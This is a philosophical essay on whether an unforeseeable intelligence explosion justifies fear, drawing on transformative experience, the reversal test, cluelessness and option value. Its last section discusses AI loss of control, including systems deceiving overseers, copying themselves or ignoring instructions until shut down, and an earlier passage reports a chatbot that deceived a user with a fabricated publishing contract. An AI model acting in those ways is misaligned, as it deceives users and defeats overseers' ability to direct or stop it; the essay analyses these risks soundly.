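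Nobody can yet grade forecasts of AI's total effect on society, but forecasters are revising them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. An 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and a 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One rise shows only that events in those nine months surprised them. If the average kept rising in every survey, that would be evidence of bias, because forecasters who expect to raise an estimate later should raise it now.

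Forecasters' accuracy about the near future has so far given little help in deciding whose views about the far future to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the questions that have since been resolved and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later study in which people predicted the results of a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. They also estimated the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more. Those who had predicted the trial well gave much the same answers as those who hadn't. The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves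 in 2030, the last year of Vinge's window.

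## Judging a future whose value cannot be imagined

People might not know whether to welcome a future even if they had a perfect forecast of it. Suppose someone today received an accurate account of the year 2126, in which nobody is ill or poor, most people share their memories with a dozen others, and hardly anyone falls in love. The reader would know that the end of illness was good, but could fully understand the account of shared memories and still have no idea whether such a life was better than an ordinary one.

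Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe the same difficulty in *The Reversal Test*, a paper about raising human intelligence. People can't know all the long-term consequences of such a change, and someone who did know them might still struggle to say whether they were good on balance. Bostrom and Ord add that people face the same uncertainty when they marry or back a major social reform, and that some of those decisions are still wiser than others.

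### Becoming a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul explains why a description may not be enough to judge a future. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and brings immortality, great strength and new senses, but vampires have to drink animal blood and avoid sunlight. All your friends have already become vampires. They say that they would never go back, but that they can't explain to a human what it's like.

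On the standard theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Paul argues that a human deciding whether to become a vampire can't do this in the way people want to. People usually put a value on a possible life by imagining themselves living it, and nobody can imagine being a vampire without having been one. As with Nagel's bat, a full description wouldn't help. So the human has no value to enter for the vampire's life, and only the experience could supply one.

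The bite also changes what the person cares about. A human who finds blood disgusting may become a vampire who loves it. Even a human who knew what drinking blood was like would have to decide whether to judge it by human tastes or by a vampire's. Paul calls an experience transformative when it both teaches the person something they couldn't have known beforehand and changes their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as an example. Paul's own examples include having a first child, and getting a cochlear implant after building a life in the Deaf community.

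How serious the problem is depends on whether the value of an unknown experience is undefined or only unknown. Paul says that it is, in a certain sense, undefined. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014), a blog post that uses the example of eating Vegemite, says instead that people don't know how much they would value the taste. If the value exists but is unknown, expected-value theory can treat it like any other unknown fact. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes this approach. In his example, a traveller in Thailand can have pineapple for breakfast, which she values at 6, or durian, a pungent fruit she has never tried. She thinks there is a 70% chance that she will love durian, which would be worth 10, and a 30% chance that it will disgust her, which would be worth 0. The durian's expected value is 7, so she should order it. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*,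 also argues that choices of Paul's kind raise no difficulties for standard theories of rational choice.

The durian calculation seems sound to me, but it depends on the 70% figure, which the traveller got from people who had eaten durian.

### From one person to a whole society

Paul accepts testimony as evidence but regards it as incomplete. Even experienced chefs disagree about durian, so the traveller can't tell whether she will like it. Paul thinks that deciding by statistics alone would leave out her own point of view, which matters most in choices about one's own life. This objection is weaker when the decision is made for a society. A minister who approves a vaccine ought to rely on impersonal facts about how people respond to it. If 70% of people benefit from some change, a minister acting for ten million people can expect about seven million to be glad and three million to be sorry,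 without knowing who will be in which group.

*Can We Make Rational Decisions to Transition to Justice?* considers a country deciding whether to become a democracy, which can ask people elsewhere who have lived through the change. No society has lived through an intelligence explosion, so nobody can supply the 70%. A few volunteers might go first, but their reports would be hard to interpret. If a superintelligence altered a thousand people's minds and they all said they were happier, the change might have been wonderful, or it might just have made them say so. Paul raises the same doubt about the vampires, because they judge being a vampire by the preferences of vampires.

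Paul proposes choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. A person may reasonably have a child, or refuse a vampire's bite, on that basis. But when a society chooses discovery, it also chooses for people who would rather not find out. An LSE blog post applies the philosopher Eric Schliesser's term "collective transformative experiences" to the Brexit referendum, in which 52% of voters decided for the other 48%. Parents make such choices for their infants, and *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* mentions work by Howard (2015) on when anyone may make them for somebody else. Unlike infants, though, most of the people an intelligence explosion would affect can decide for themselves. Paul's approach also requires that somebody survive the transformation to discover what they have become.

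Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) deals with the change in values. He treats a person rather like a group made up of past, present and future selves, and scores each possible life by a weighted average of the values its selves give it. Suppose a woman values human life at 8 and a vampire's life at 2, but would value the vampire's life at 9 once she was living it. Leaving her past selves aside, staying human scores 8, because her present and future selves would both value it at 8. If both selves count equally, becoming a vampire scores 5.5. It scores higher than staying human only if her present self gets less than a seventh of the weight.

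The weights are harder to set for a society. Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021) raises a small version of the problem by asking whether people should judge social media by the preferences they had before or after they became users. After an intelligence explosion, trillions of future minds might love a world that nearly everyone now living would hate. If each mind counts equally, the future minds' preferences easily outweigh those of people alive today, and whoever builds these minds could make sure that they approve. Giving them less weight avoids this, but somebody has to decide how much less. In Pettigrew's original case the person whose life is at stake decides, but in a society it may be whoever controls the technology.

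### Changing without choosing

People can also enter a new life without deciding to. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People *opt* when they face a transformative and often irreversible choice and make it themselves. They *convert* when something pushes them into new values without a real choice, and they *drift* when a series of small steps commits them before they notice. Ji argues that AI can make converting and drifting look like opting.

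One case in the paper involves a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them for months, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It told him where to go to sign the contract, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

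The chatbot's claims were false, but Ji thinks that accurate systems can cause a similar problem. An AI system can estimate a student's chance of getting into a course, but not what it will mean to become the person who took it. A confident percentage makes it easy to overlook the second question. Ji's philosophical argument and few examples don't show how often this happens. Parents and careers advisers have also always given confident advice about lives they couldn't foresee.

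Ji applies the idea to groups as well as individuals, and drifting seems a plausible way for a society to reach an intelligence explosion. Each company could adopt a slightly better system without anyone voting on where this leads. Ji wants AI systems to be honest about what they can't predict and to take account of how little room for error some users have. When AI guidance leads people to bad outcomes, Ji wants institutions to help them recover the alternatives they lost. That might work for a student who can retrain, but a change to the whole world may be irreversible.

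### The shock of a better world

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Eutopia is Scary* that the reactions of people today are an unreliable way to judge an unfamiliar future, because even a good future should be expected to shock us. He imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin from the 18th century to the early 21st. Franklin might agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Stories about perfect societies are usually reassuring and dull, but Yudkowsky expects a "eutopia", a future that is actually good, to make us uncomfortable because it is better.

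If he is right, shock is weak evidence that a future is bad. Suppose that 99% of bad futures would shock us. If only 20% of good futures would, then someone who initially thought good and bad futures equally likely should be about 83% sure that a shocking future was bad. If 90% of good futures would shock us too, the figure falls to 52%, barely above the 50% they started with.

Shock isn't evidence that a future is good, either. Yudkowsky calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs, and he thinks most possible changes would make things worse. Anyone who forgets this can use his argument to excuse harm. For example, a Soviet official seizing peasants' grain in 1932 could have dismissed their horror as the natural reaction of backward people to a better world.

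Franklin could judge some of the changes since his time by values he already held. He lost a four-year-old son to smallpox, so he wouldn't need modern values to appreciate that the disease is gone. He would probably be horrified by nuclear weapons, with good reason. Racial equality might shock him at first, but he owned slaves for decades and ended his life as president of an abolition society, so he could change his mind about such things. His example is less useful for changes that people approve of only because they grew up with them. A modern reader who says that those changes have improved life is in the same position as Paul's vampires.

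Yudkowsky also tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place. He loved the idea of science as public knowledge, so he imagined a society without textbooks, where discussing science in public was as rude as giving away the end of a film. He added other ideas that offended him but were arguably good. Before long he was drawn to this world and wondered whether getting rid of textbooks might be sensible. He suspected that his earlier, safer visions had appealed to him because he lived in constant danger of death, and that they would matter less to people who were not so frightened. He may have found a good idea, but people get used to bad ideas too, so the fading of his shock is no better evidence of the idea's value than the shock was.

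### Why utopias sound unpleasant

People tend to dislike descriptions of future worlds that are meant to be attractive. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports testing several descriptions on a few hundred people. None reached an average of 4 on a five-point scale. The most popular was a world in which everyone is rich and can do anything that doesn't interfere with others. Karnofsky hadn't expected this, because most of the respondents were on the political left. A utopia built around government did very badly.

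Karnofsky thinks that utopias are hard to describe appealingly, but that a very good world is still possible. A world without conflict sounds dull, because people get much of their satisfaction and many of their friendships from dealing with difficulties. A detailed picture of daily life sounds uniform, because any one way of living suits only a few people. And anything far from the present sounds alien, because people value many things about their lives that they can't easily name. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest on art, sport and learning. Each feature sounds like an improvement, but when he pictures the whole community, he imagines fake smiles and people afraid to complain.

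An author can avoid some of this by promising freedom and leaving out the details, but then readers have nothing to picture. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Actually possible* that concrete utopias look like slightly altered versions of the present and understate how much better life could get, while "sublime" ones, which stress that a perfect future is beyond our understanding, lose their substance and emotional appeal. He suggests starting from the best moments of actual lives and imagining further improvement in the same direction. This gives readers a familiar starting point, but it doesn't help them imagine goods of a kind nobody has yet experienced.

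Readers may also judge a utopia by how they would feel when first hearing about it, rather than when living in it. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky's advice to authors, recommends imagining a typical day for someone who has lived in the utopia for a while. A poor and exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that nobody in heaven ever has to work, but might enjoy life without work less after two months.

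Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can do everything better than they can. Besides losing their jobs, people wouldn't need to exercise if a pill kept them just as fit, and a machine might be better at bringing up their children. They could still enjoy pleasures, games and traditions, and set themselves goals for the sake of having them. Technology could also remove boredom by altering the brain. But a person who never feels bored might still lead a life with little of interest in it, and describing the technology can't settle whether that life is good, because that is a question about values.

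### The reversal test

If people's reactions to an unfamiliar future are unreliable, they need a way to tell good reasons for preferring the present from mere attachment to it. Psychologists have found that people often favour an option just because it is the existing one, a tendency called status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord propose testing for it by asking anyone who thinks that increasing something would be bad whether decreasing it would be good. If the answer is no, the person has to explain why the present amount is best.

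The US President's Council on Bioethics worried in a report that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them. It added that it wouldn't want to shorten lives either, and that it didn't regard the present lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if both longer and shorter lives would be worse, the council needs to explain why the present length is about right. Without that explanation, the most likely reason its members favor the present length is that they were used to it.

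Some preferences for the status quo pass the test. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings, so it makes sense to oppose a change in either direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel's objection to parents choosing their children's genes passes for a different reason. He seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children, so he would welcome a change that gave them less.

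Bostrom and Ord add a second test for people who say they worry about the cost or risk of changing. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would raise intelligence just enough to cancel it out. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than they were before it arrived. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. But people will then have the same higher intelligence that the therapy alone would have given them, so it is hard to see why taking the therapy without the poison would have been bad.

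This makes a good case for modest improvements to human intelligence, but it is much less informative about superintelligence. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. Suppose the ideal amount of something is 60 and the present amount is 50. An increase of 5 would be an improvement. An increase of 40 would leave it 30 away from the ideal instead of 10, and a decrease of 40 would be even worse. Someone who opposed both large changes would be right, even though the present amount isn't ideal. Some critics of AI would also pass the basic test easily, because they would happily return to the weaker systems of a few years ago.

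Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty can count in favour of a change. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe couldn't have foreseen literature, music or humour. This is a fair reason not to consider only the dangers that people can picture. But no *Australopithecus* survives to enjoy these benefits, and a member of the tribe might reasonably have cared about that.

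### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends such loyalty to existing things, arguing for a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. People who love a painting or a person value that particular one, and don't see it as interchangeable with another of equal value. In the Bible, God allows Satan to kill Job's ten children and later gives him ten more. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses the story to show that replacing what was lost doesn't make up for losing it, even if the new children were better.

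Nebel argues that Cohen's principle gives opponents of enhancement a partial defence against the reversal test. A large increase or decrease in intelligence might destroy ways of life worth keeping, which is a reason to oppose both, though the benefits of higher intelligence might still outweigh it. The principle also doesn't protect everything that exists, such as injustice or mere custom. If a genie offered to move British traffic to the right without any drawbacks or risk, many people would see no reason to stay on the left just because that is the custom. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that many of Cohen's examples can be explained another way. An old building's history may make it worth more than an otherwise better new one, in which case keeping it is choosing the more valuable thing.

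The principle gives people a reason to object to an intelligence explosion that might replace them with other minds, even if they accept that those minds would be happier, wiser and more numerous. But it would also give the new minds a reason to preserve their own world once it existed. Each side could rationally prefer the world it already had, so the principle can't show which world is better.

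Alexander Chislenko, a commentator in the 1998 debate about Vinge's ideas, thought the Singularity was threatening partly because it might remove most of what people identify with. Changing something familiar beyond recognition, he wrote, "looks much like destruction", even if the change is an improvement. He called this "death forward". He proposed that people "junk the outdated concept of static identity" and think of themselves as processes.

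Growing up fits this view well. Bostrom and Ord note that children change profoundly as they mature, and that nobody thinks this is bad for them. Adults who gradually became far more intelligent might regard their earlier selves as people now regard their own childhood. But Job's second family didn't continue the lives of the first, and machines that replaced humanity might not continue anyone's life either. Even for people who survive as a process, Chislenko's answer leaves open whether the process is going well, since dementia also changes a person gradually and few people would choose it.

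## Whether not knowing the outcome is a reason for fear

Many people who think nobody can know what lies beyond an intelligence explosion also treat this as a reason to fear it. They seldom spell out why, but the argument seems to be:

1. Nobody can know what the world after an intelligence explosion will be like.
2. If nobody can know what something will be like, nobody can show that it is safe.
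3. Fear is the fitting response to anything that nobody can show to be safe.
4. So fear is the fitting response to an intelligence explosion.

Taken literally, the claim that nobody can know what follows an intelligence explosion is too strong, because people can already work out some limits on what a superintelligence could do, and they could predict more if they knew its goals. It's more plausible that nobody today knows enough to rule out a catastrophe. That may be enough for the rest of the argument, but it is ordinary uncertainty about a powerful technology rather than an event horizon beyond which nothing can be predicted.

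People can also know that something is safe without knowing what it will be like. A biologist may not know what an unfamiliar microbe will do in a sealed dish, but know that it can't survive outside, and that one fact is enough to limit the possible harm. For a superintelligence, the equivalent fact might be that it cares about people, or that it can't affect anything outside a closed system. Nobody has established either, so nobody can currently show that an intelligence explosion would be safe. But if researchers did establish one of them, the future could be safe and still be just as hard to picture.

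### What makes fear fitting

Philosophers call an emotion fitting if it matches its object. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, Fritz gives the example of someone whose envy of a rival's promotion stops being fitting once they learn that the rival wasn't promoted. Whether an emotion is useful is a separate matter. If a billionaire offered you $1,000 not to be amused by a very funny joke, amusement would cost you money but would still fit the joke.

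According to Blatter's *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (2025), fear is a fitting response to danger, meaning a probability of harm to something of value. *Fear beyond danger* argues that fear also depends on whether a person can handle the danger. A snake's venom is as harmful to a trained handler as to a hiker, but the handler has the snake under control. On both accounts, fear needs some reason to expect harm, and the lack of proof that something is safe isn't one. For example, people don't fear a newly discovered species of moss just because nobody has shown that it's harmless.

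Anxiety can be fitting on weaker grounds than fear. According to No Subject, an online encyclopedia of psychoanalysis, Freud held that fear has a definite object, while in anxiety a person expects a danger that may be unknown. Fritz argues that anxiety is fitting whenever an outcome would be bad and a person's evidence doesn't settle whether it will happen. Suppose someone enters you against your will in a lottery with 1,000 slips of paper. If your slip is drawn, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety seems fitting, although the chance is only 0.1%, and Fritz thinks it would still be fitting with 100,000 slips.

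If Fritz is right, not knowing the outcome comes close to justifying anxiety. But anxiety then also fits the chance of cancer, a car accident or a new war next year. It also fits a future without superintelligence, which nobody can show to be safe either. If anxiety fits every option, it can't be a reason to choose one over another.

An intelligence explosion seems to call for far more anxiety than a car journey if an emotion should be stronger when the outcome is worse or more likely. But then people have to estimate how bad the outcome could be and how likely it is, which they can't do if the future is strictly unknowable.

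The philosopher Charlie Kurth thinks anxiety is fitting only if a person also has reason to find out more about the threat and reduce their exposure to it. By that standard, anxiety would be less fitting if the outcome were strictly unknowable, because there would be nothing to find out. Fritz doubts this condition is necessary, and one of his examples seems to count against it. Someone trapped behind an unbreakable transparent barrier watches a child play with a toy that has a 5% chance of blinding the child in one eye. The onlooker cannot help, but it would be strange for them to feel nothing.

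### Reasons to expect harm

Suppose an employee gets a message asking her to see the head of the company tomorrow, with no explanation. If such meetings lead to promotion as often as dismissal, she has as much reason to hope as to fear. If the company announced this morning that it was cutting jobs, she has reason to expect bad news. She doesn't know what her boss will say in either case, so her ignorance can't explain why fear is more fitting in the second. Even odds can also justify fear if dismissal would be much worse than promotion would be good, but to judge that she has to know something about what each would mean for her.

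The case for fearing an intelligence explosion therefore has to rest on something people know or reasonably believe about it. One possible reason for fear is that most arrangements of the world don't suit humans, who need air with enough oxygen, a narrow range of temperatures, and food. Almost any random rearrangement of the Earth's matter would kill everyone, so it may seem that a world transformed in an unknown way would probably kill them too.

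Counting possible arrangements gives a probability only if every arrangement is equally likely. Greaves's *Cluelessness* illustrates the problem with a person about to take a book from a shelf where each cover is a single colour. If "red" and "not red" are equally likely, the chance of red is 1/2. If there are ten possible colours and each is equally likely, it's 1/10. In the same way, the chance that the future suits humans is 1/2 if the only alternative is that it doesn't, and close to zero if every arrangement of atoms counts separately. Neither figure is evidence about the future, because each depends on how the possibilities are divided. Most arrangements of an airliner's parts can't fly, but airliners do, because engineers choose an arrangement that works.

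Engineers want an airliner to fly, but a superintelligence might transform the world for a purpose that took no account of people. Nothing would then keep the result within the narrow range of conditions in which people can live. This is a good reason for fear, but it depends on a belief about the machine's goals. Developers' difficulty in giving AI systems the goals they intend is much better evidence for that belief than the claim that most possible goals leave people out, because developers don't choose goals at random.

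People may also fear an unknown change because it could destroy friendships, places and ways of life that they love. As Cohen argued, they may reasonably want to keep these even if something better could replace them. But a change can also remove existing evils. About 60 million people die every year, many of them after long illnesses. The present may not last, either. In the 1998 debate about Vinge's ideas, the novelist David Brin warned that the means of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity was doomed without a rapid growth in wisdom. He said he believed a Singularity was likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". That is a reason to hope for a Singularity rather than to expect one, but it shows that avoiding the unknown can also be dangerous.

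An intelligence explosion may be impossible to undo, which would make its successes permanent as well as its mistakes. The eradication of smallpox would be worth much less if the disease came back every ten years. Fisher and the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that the irreversibility of an action "does not mean that it should not be undertaken" (quoted in Fisher and Hanemann, 1985, *Quasi-Option Value*). How much irreversibility matters depends largely on what people could learn before they act.

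### What waiting is worth

Suppose an irreversible change is equally likely to be worth +100 or -100, and leaving things as they are is worth 0. People can make the change now or give up 5 to find out more first.

| What people do | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead at once | 0.5 × 100 - 0.5 × 100 | 0 |
| Never go ahead | Nothing changes | 0 |
| Find out, then go ahead only if the change is good | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 - 5 | 45 |
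| Investigate with 80% accuracy, then go ahead if the answer is "good" | 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 - 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 - 5 | 25 |
| Wait but learn nothing | 0 - 5 | -5 |

Waiting is valuable here because it lets people accept the good change and refuse the bad one. The investigation only has to be right more than 55% of the time to be worthwhile. If it is no better than a coin toss, people lose 5 and face the same gamble as before.

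Irreversibility matters because it stops people from finding out whether a change is good by trying it. If they could undo a bad change immediately with a loss of 4, going ahead at once would be worth 0.5 × 100 - 0.5 × 4 = 48, slightly more than investigating first.

Economists call the gain from this kind of delay quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farming. The farmland's value is known, but the forest might contain valuable genetic information. If it does, preserving it is worth 320 in total, compared with 140 for clearing it later. If it doesn't, preserving it is worth only 60, so the government should clear it. Waiting lets the government find out which is true while it still has a choice. The chapter lists three elements: uncertainty, irreversibility, and waiting and learning. It adds that delay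 gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved.

A good case for delaying superintelligence needs uncertainty that people can reduce, for example by learning how to check an AI system's goals. People who want delay because the effects are unknowable therefore have a weaker case the more literally they mean "unknowable".

Someone who dislikes risk could still refuse the gamble altogether. If losing 100 matters twice as much as gaining 100, going ahead blindly at even odds is worth 0.5 × 100 - 0.5 × 200 = -50, so refusing is better. But this argument supports refusing permanently rather than waiting. It also assumes that people can compare the size of the possible gains and losses, and that refusing would leave them safe.

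The loss from waiting can be far greater than 5, and in the example waiting stops being worthwhile once that loss reaches 50. The OECD chapter points out that waiting for better climate science keeps governments from wasting money on unnecessary measures, but that warming continues in the meantime and may itself be irreversible. While people wait for superintelligence, some will die of diseases it might have cured. A careful developer that waits may also lose its lead to a careless one.

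People may also be unable to learn what they need without going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between learning that depends on development and learning that doesn't. An oil company may have to drill to find out how much oil lies under the seabed, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down. If only development can provide the information, the case for *some* development is stronger. How much development is justified depends on how quickly people learn from it. A company can drill a few exploratory wells without committing to develop the whole field.

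AI involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can study existing systems without building stronger ones, but some problems may appear only in stronger systems. That possibility could justify building a somewhat stronger system under close supervision, if people could still stop afterwards. It doesn't justify starting an intelligence explosion to see what happens, because the information would arrive too late to use.

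### Whether anyone would have a reason to steer

Bostrom objected in 1998 that if the Singularity were strictly unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. A safety test might make a good outcome more likely, less likely, or neither, and nobody could find out which. People who call for caution because the future is unknowable are assuming that caution would help, which is a prediction about that future.

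If the world after the Singularity were strictly unpredictable, people could still try to prevent it. But they would be comparing a fairly familiar world with one they knew nothing about. They would have no grounds for calling the unknown world worse, so they would need some other reason to prevent the Singularity.

Philosophers have debated a more general version of this problem, called "cluelessness". In 2000 James Lenman argued that people are ignorant of nearly all the consequences of their actions. Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, which changes the journeys of others. Some of those others will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who does different things and has different descendants.

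These effects don't fade over time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or -1, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero. The unforeseen effects of helping the old lady could therefore easily outweigh the benefit to her.

Greaves still thinks people can reasonably ignore such effects when deciding what to do. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might refusing to help, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. The two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, so the decision depends on the foreseeable benefit. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* similarly argues that baseless speculation about distant effects gives no reason to revise an estimate that an action will save one life.

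If every effect on the world after an intelligence explosion were like this, that world would have no bearing on people's decisions. They would choose between AI policies by the policies' foreseeable effects before the explosion, such as cost and convenience. This supports Bostrom's objection, and it also means that fear of the unknown world, however strong, couldn't help anyone decide what to do.

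Actual decisions are harder, because people have real reasons on both sides. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the future size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out. A pause in AI development raises the same difficulty, because it could give safety researchers more time or it could help less careful developers catch up.

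*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) makes the more optimistic argument that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, even if nobody can trace the effects of a single act. This is reassuring about practices people have tried many times, such as honesty or vaccination, but less so about an intelligence explosion, which has no track record.

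Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in a complex case should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose your evidence puts the chance that the +100 or -100 change is good anywhere from 30% to 60%. Going ahead blindly then has an expected value between -40 and +20, and refusing is worth 0. A permissive rule rejects an option only if another does better at every probability in the range, so it allows both. A strict rule rejects an option if another does better at even one probability in the range, so it allows neither. That might explain the "decision discomfort" that Greaves thinks people feel in such cases. A little more evidence may not help. If it moves the range to 32–62%, neither rule's answer changes.

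This changes if people can first carry out a reliable investigation that lowers the value of every outcome by 5. Investigating then has an expected value between 25 and 55 across the original range of probabilities, and it is better than both going ahead and refusing whenever the chance of a good outcome is between 5% and 95%. So people can have a strong reason to investigate even if they have very little idea of the odds, provided the investigation would work.

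The case for investigating also holds if people should just settle on one probability and act on it, a sceptical view that Greaves takes seriously. It therefore does not depend on the choice of 30% and 60% as the ends of the range, which may seem arbitrary.

### Hope, awe and curiosity

The uncertainty that makes anxiety fitting also seems to make hope fitting. Fritz quotes the philosopher Matthew Benton, who holds that a person may hope for something if it might or might not happen. An intelligence explosion that might cure every disease or kill everyone would meet the conditions for both emotions.

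An unknown outcome justifies hope or fear only if there is some reason to expect good or harm. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't model the Singularity, but was confident that its moral value would far outweigh humanity's, because superintelligent minds would be better at working out what is good and doing it. He thought that if they exterminated someone, that person would agree with their reasons if that person became equally intelligent. His hope assumed that moral questions have true answers which intelligence helps to find, and he admitted that if morality was arbitrary, he "could be suicidally wrong".

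Awe and curiosity don't require judging whether the outcome will be good. Awe fits things that are vast and hard to take in, whether or not they are dangerous. Someone watching a storm from the shore may feel awe, while a sailor caught in it has more reason for fear. Curiosity fits questions worth answering, especially when there is some way to look for the answer. If the future after an intelligence explosion were strictly unknowable, awe would probably suit it better than fear, but feeling awe wouldn't help people decide whether to bring that future about.

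Even if fear and hope were equally fitting, fear might be more useful. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1979 that people have a duty to seek out fear of what technology may do to future generations. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* that Jonas thought people need feelings to move them to act but feel little for descendants they will never meet, so they have to imagine the harm vividly enough to be frightened by it. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, notes that Jonas favoured prophecies of doom over prophecies of hope when technology threatened people or the environment. In a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas says that people make such prophecies to stop them from coming true, so it would be unjust to mock the people who made them when things turn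 out well.

That is a fair defence of alarmists, since a warning can look false because people heeded it and prevented the harm. But Jonas wanted people to imagine particular harms and prevent them, which they can't do if they can foresee nothing about the future. His preference for prophecies of doom also leads to conflicting advice when both sides predict doom, as Brin's warning about weapons suggests. Jonas himself called fear a useful "first word", not the last, and accepted that what people fear most isn't always what they should fear most.

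The Stoics thought people were better off without fear. In *Be Not Afraid*, Paytas (2021) quotes Seneca's remark that anyone who is afraid "resembles a madman". Fritz doesn't go that far, because anxiety can help people think carefully about a danger they can do something about. When they can't do anything, it mostly makes them miserable. Fritz imagines someone waiting for news of a loved one's surgery who receives an injection that removes all anxiety. The person still cares just as much about the patient. Someone could likewise believe that an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, and spend years trying to prevent one, without feeling afraid.

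## How fear of the unknown differs from fear of losing control

Many people who worry about superintelligence fear both that nobody can foresee the world it would create and that nobody could steer or stop it. These fears are different. A driver whose car skids on ice has lost control but can see where the car is going. On a dry road, most drivers can stop whenever they like, even though they have little idea how their brakes work.

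### What counts as losing control

The nearest thing to an official definition of loss of control comes from the second *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. They think this would require three things. An AI system would need abilities that could undermine human control, such as deceiving its overseers or copying itself to other computers. It would need a tendency to use them that way. And people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity to do so, for instance with permission to run code or move money. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction.

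The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from a panel set up by the UN, defines loss of control more broadly, as any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An agent that ignores its instructions for an afternoon, until engineers manage to switch it off, arguably meets this definition but not the stricter one. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, also found this split more widely, between definitions based on losing reliable direction or oversight and those based on having no clear way to get control back.

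Neither the UN panel's definition nor the stricter one depends on whether people can foresee what the system will do. Two old thought experiments show how much control and foresight can differ.

In 1998 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible. He used the example to argue that great intelligence doesn't bring sensible goals, and he thought the only implausible part was that anybody would choose to build such a thing. The result would be a great many benches and no people, which is easy to describe because park benches are familiar.

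Vinge had imagined almost the opposite in 1993. In his example, a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities could grant the owner's "every safe wish" and still have 99.9% of its time free. People would then live among benevolent gods in "a new universe we never really understood".

| | People can direct it and stop it | People can't direct it or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **People understand what it will do to the world** | An ordinary bridge: engineers know what load it can bear, and officials can close it | Bostrom's park-bench maker, once it is too powerful to stop |
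| **People don't understand what it will do to the world** | Vinge's willing servant | A superintelligence whose goals nobody chose or knows |

Understanding and control are both matters of degree. For example, people could predict the park-bench maker's result but not each step toward it, a state called Vingean uncertainty. The table helps explain why people so often treat the two fears as one. Discussions of superintelligence tend to start with a powerful mind whose goals are unknown, and both fears apply to such a mind.

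The two fears also need different evidence. Fear is justified when there is some reason to expect harm. A powerful machine that doesn't care about people and can't be stopped is such a reason, but the strangeness of the servant's universe isn't one by itself.

### What alignment would leave unsolved

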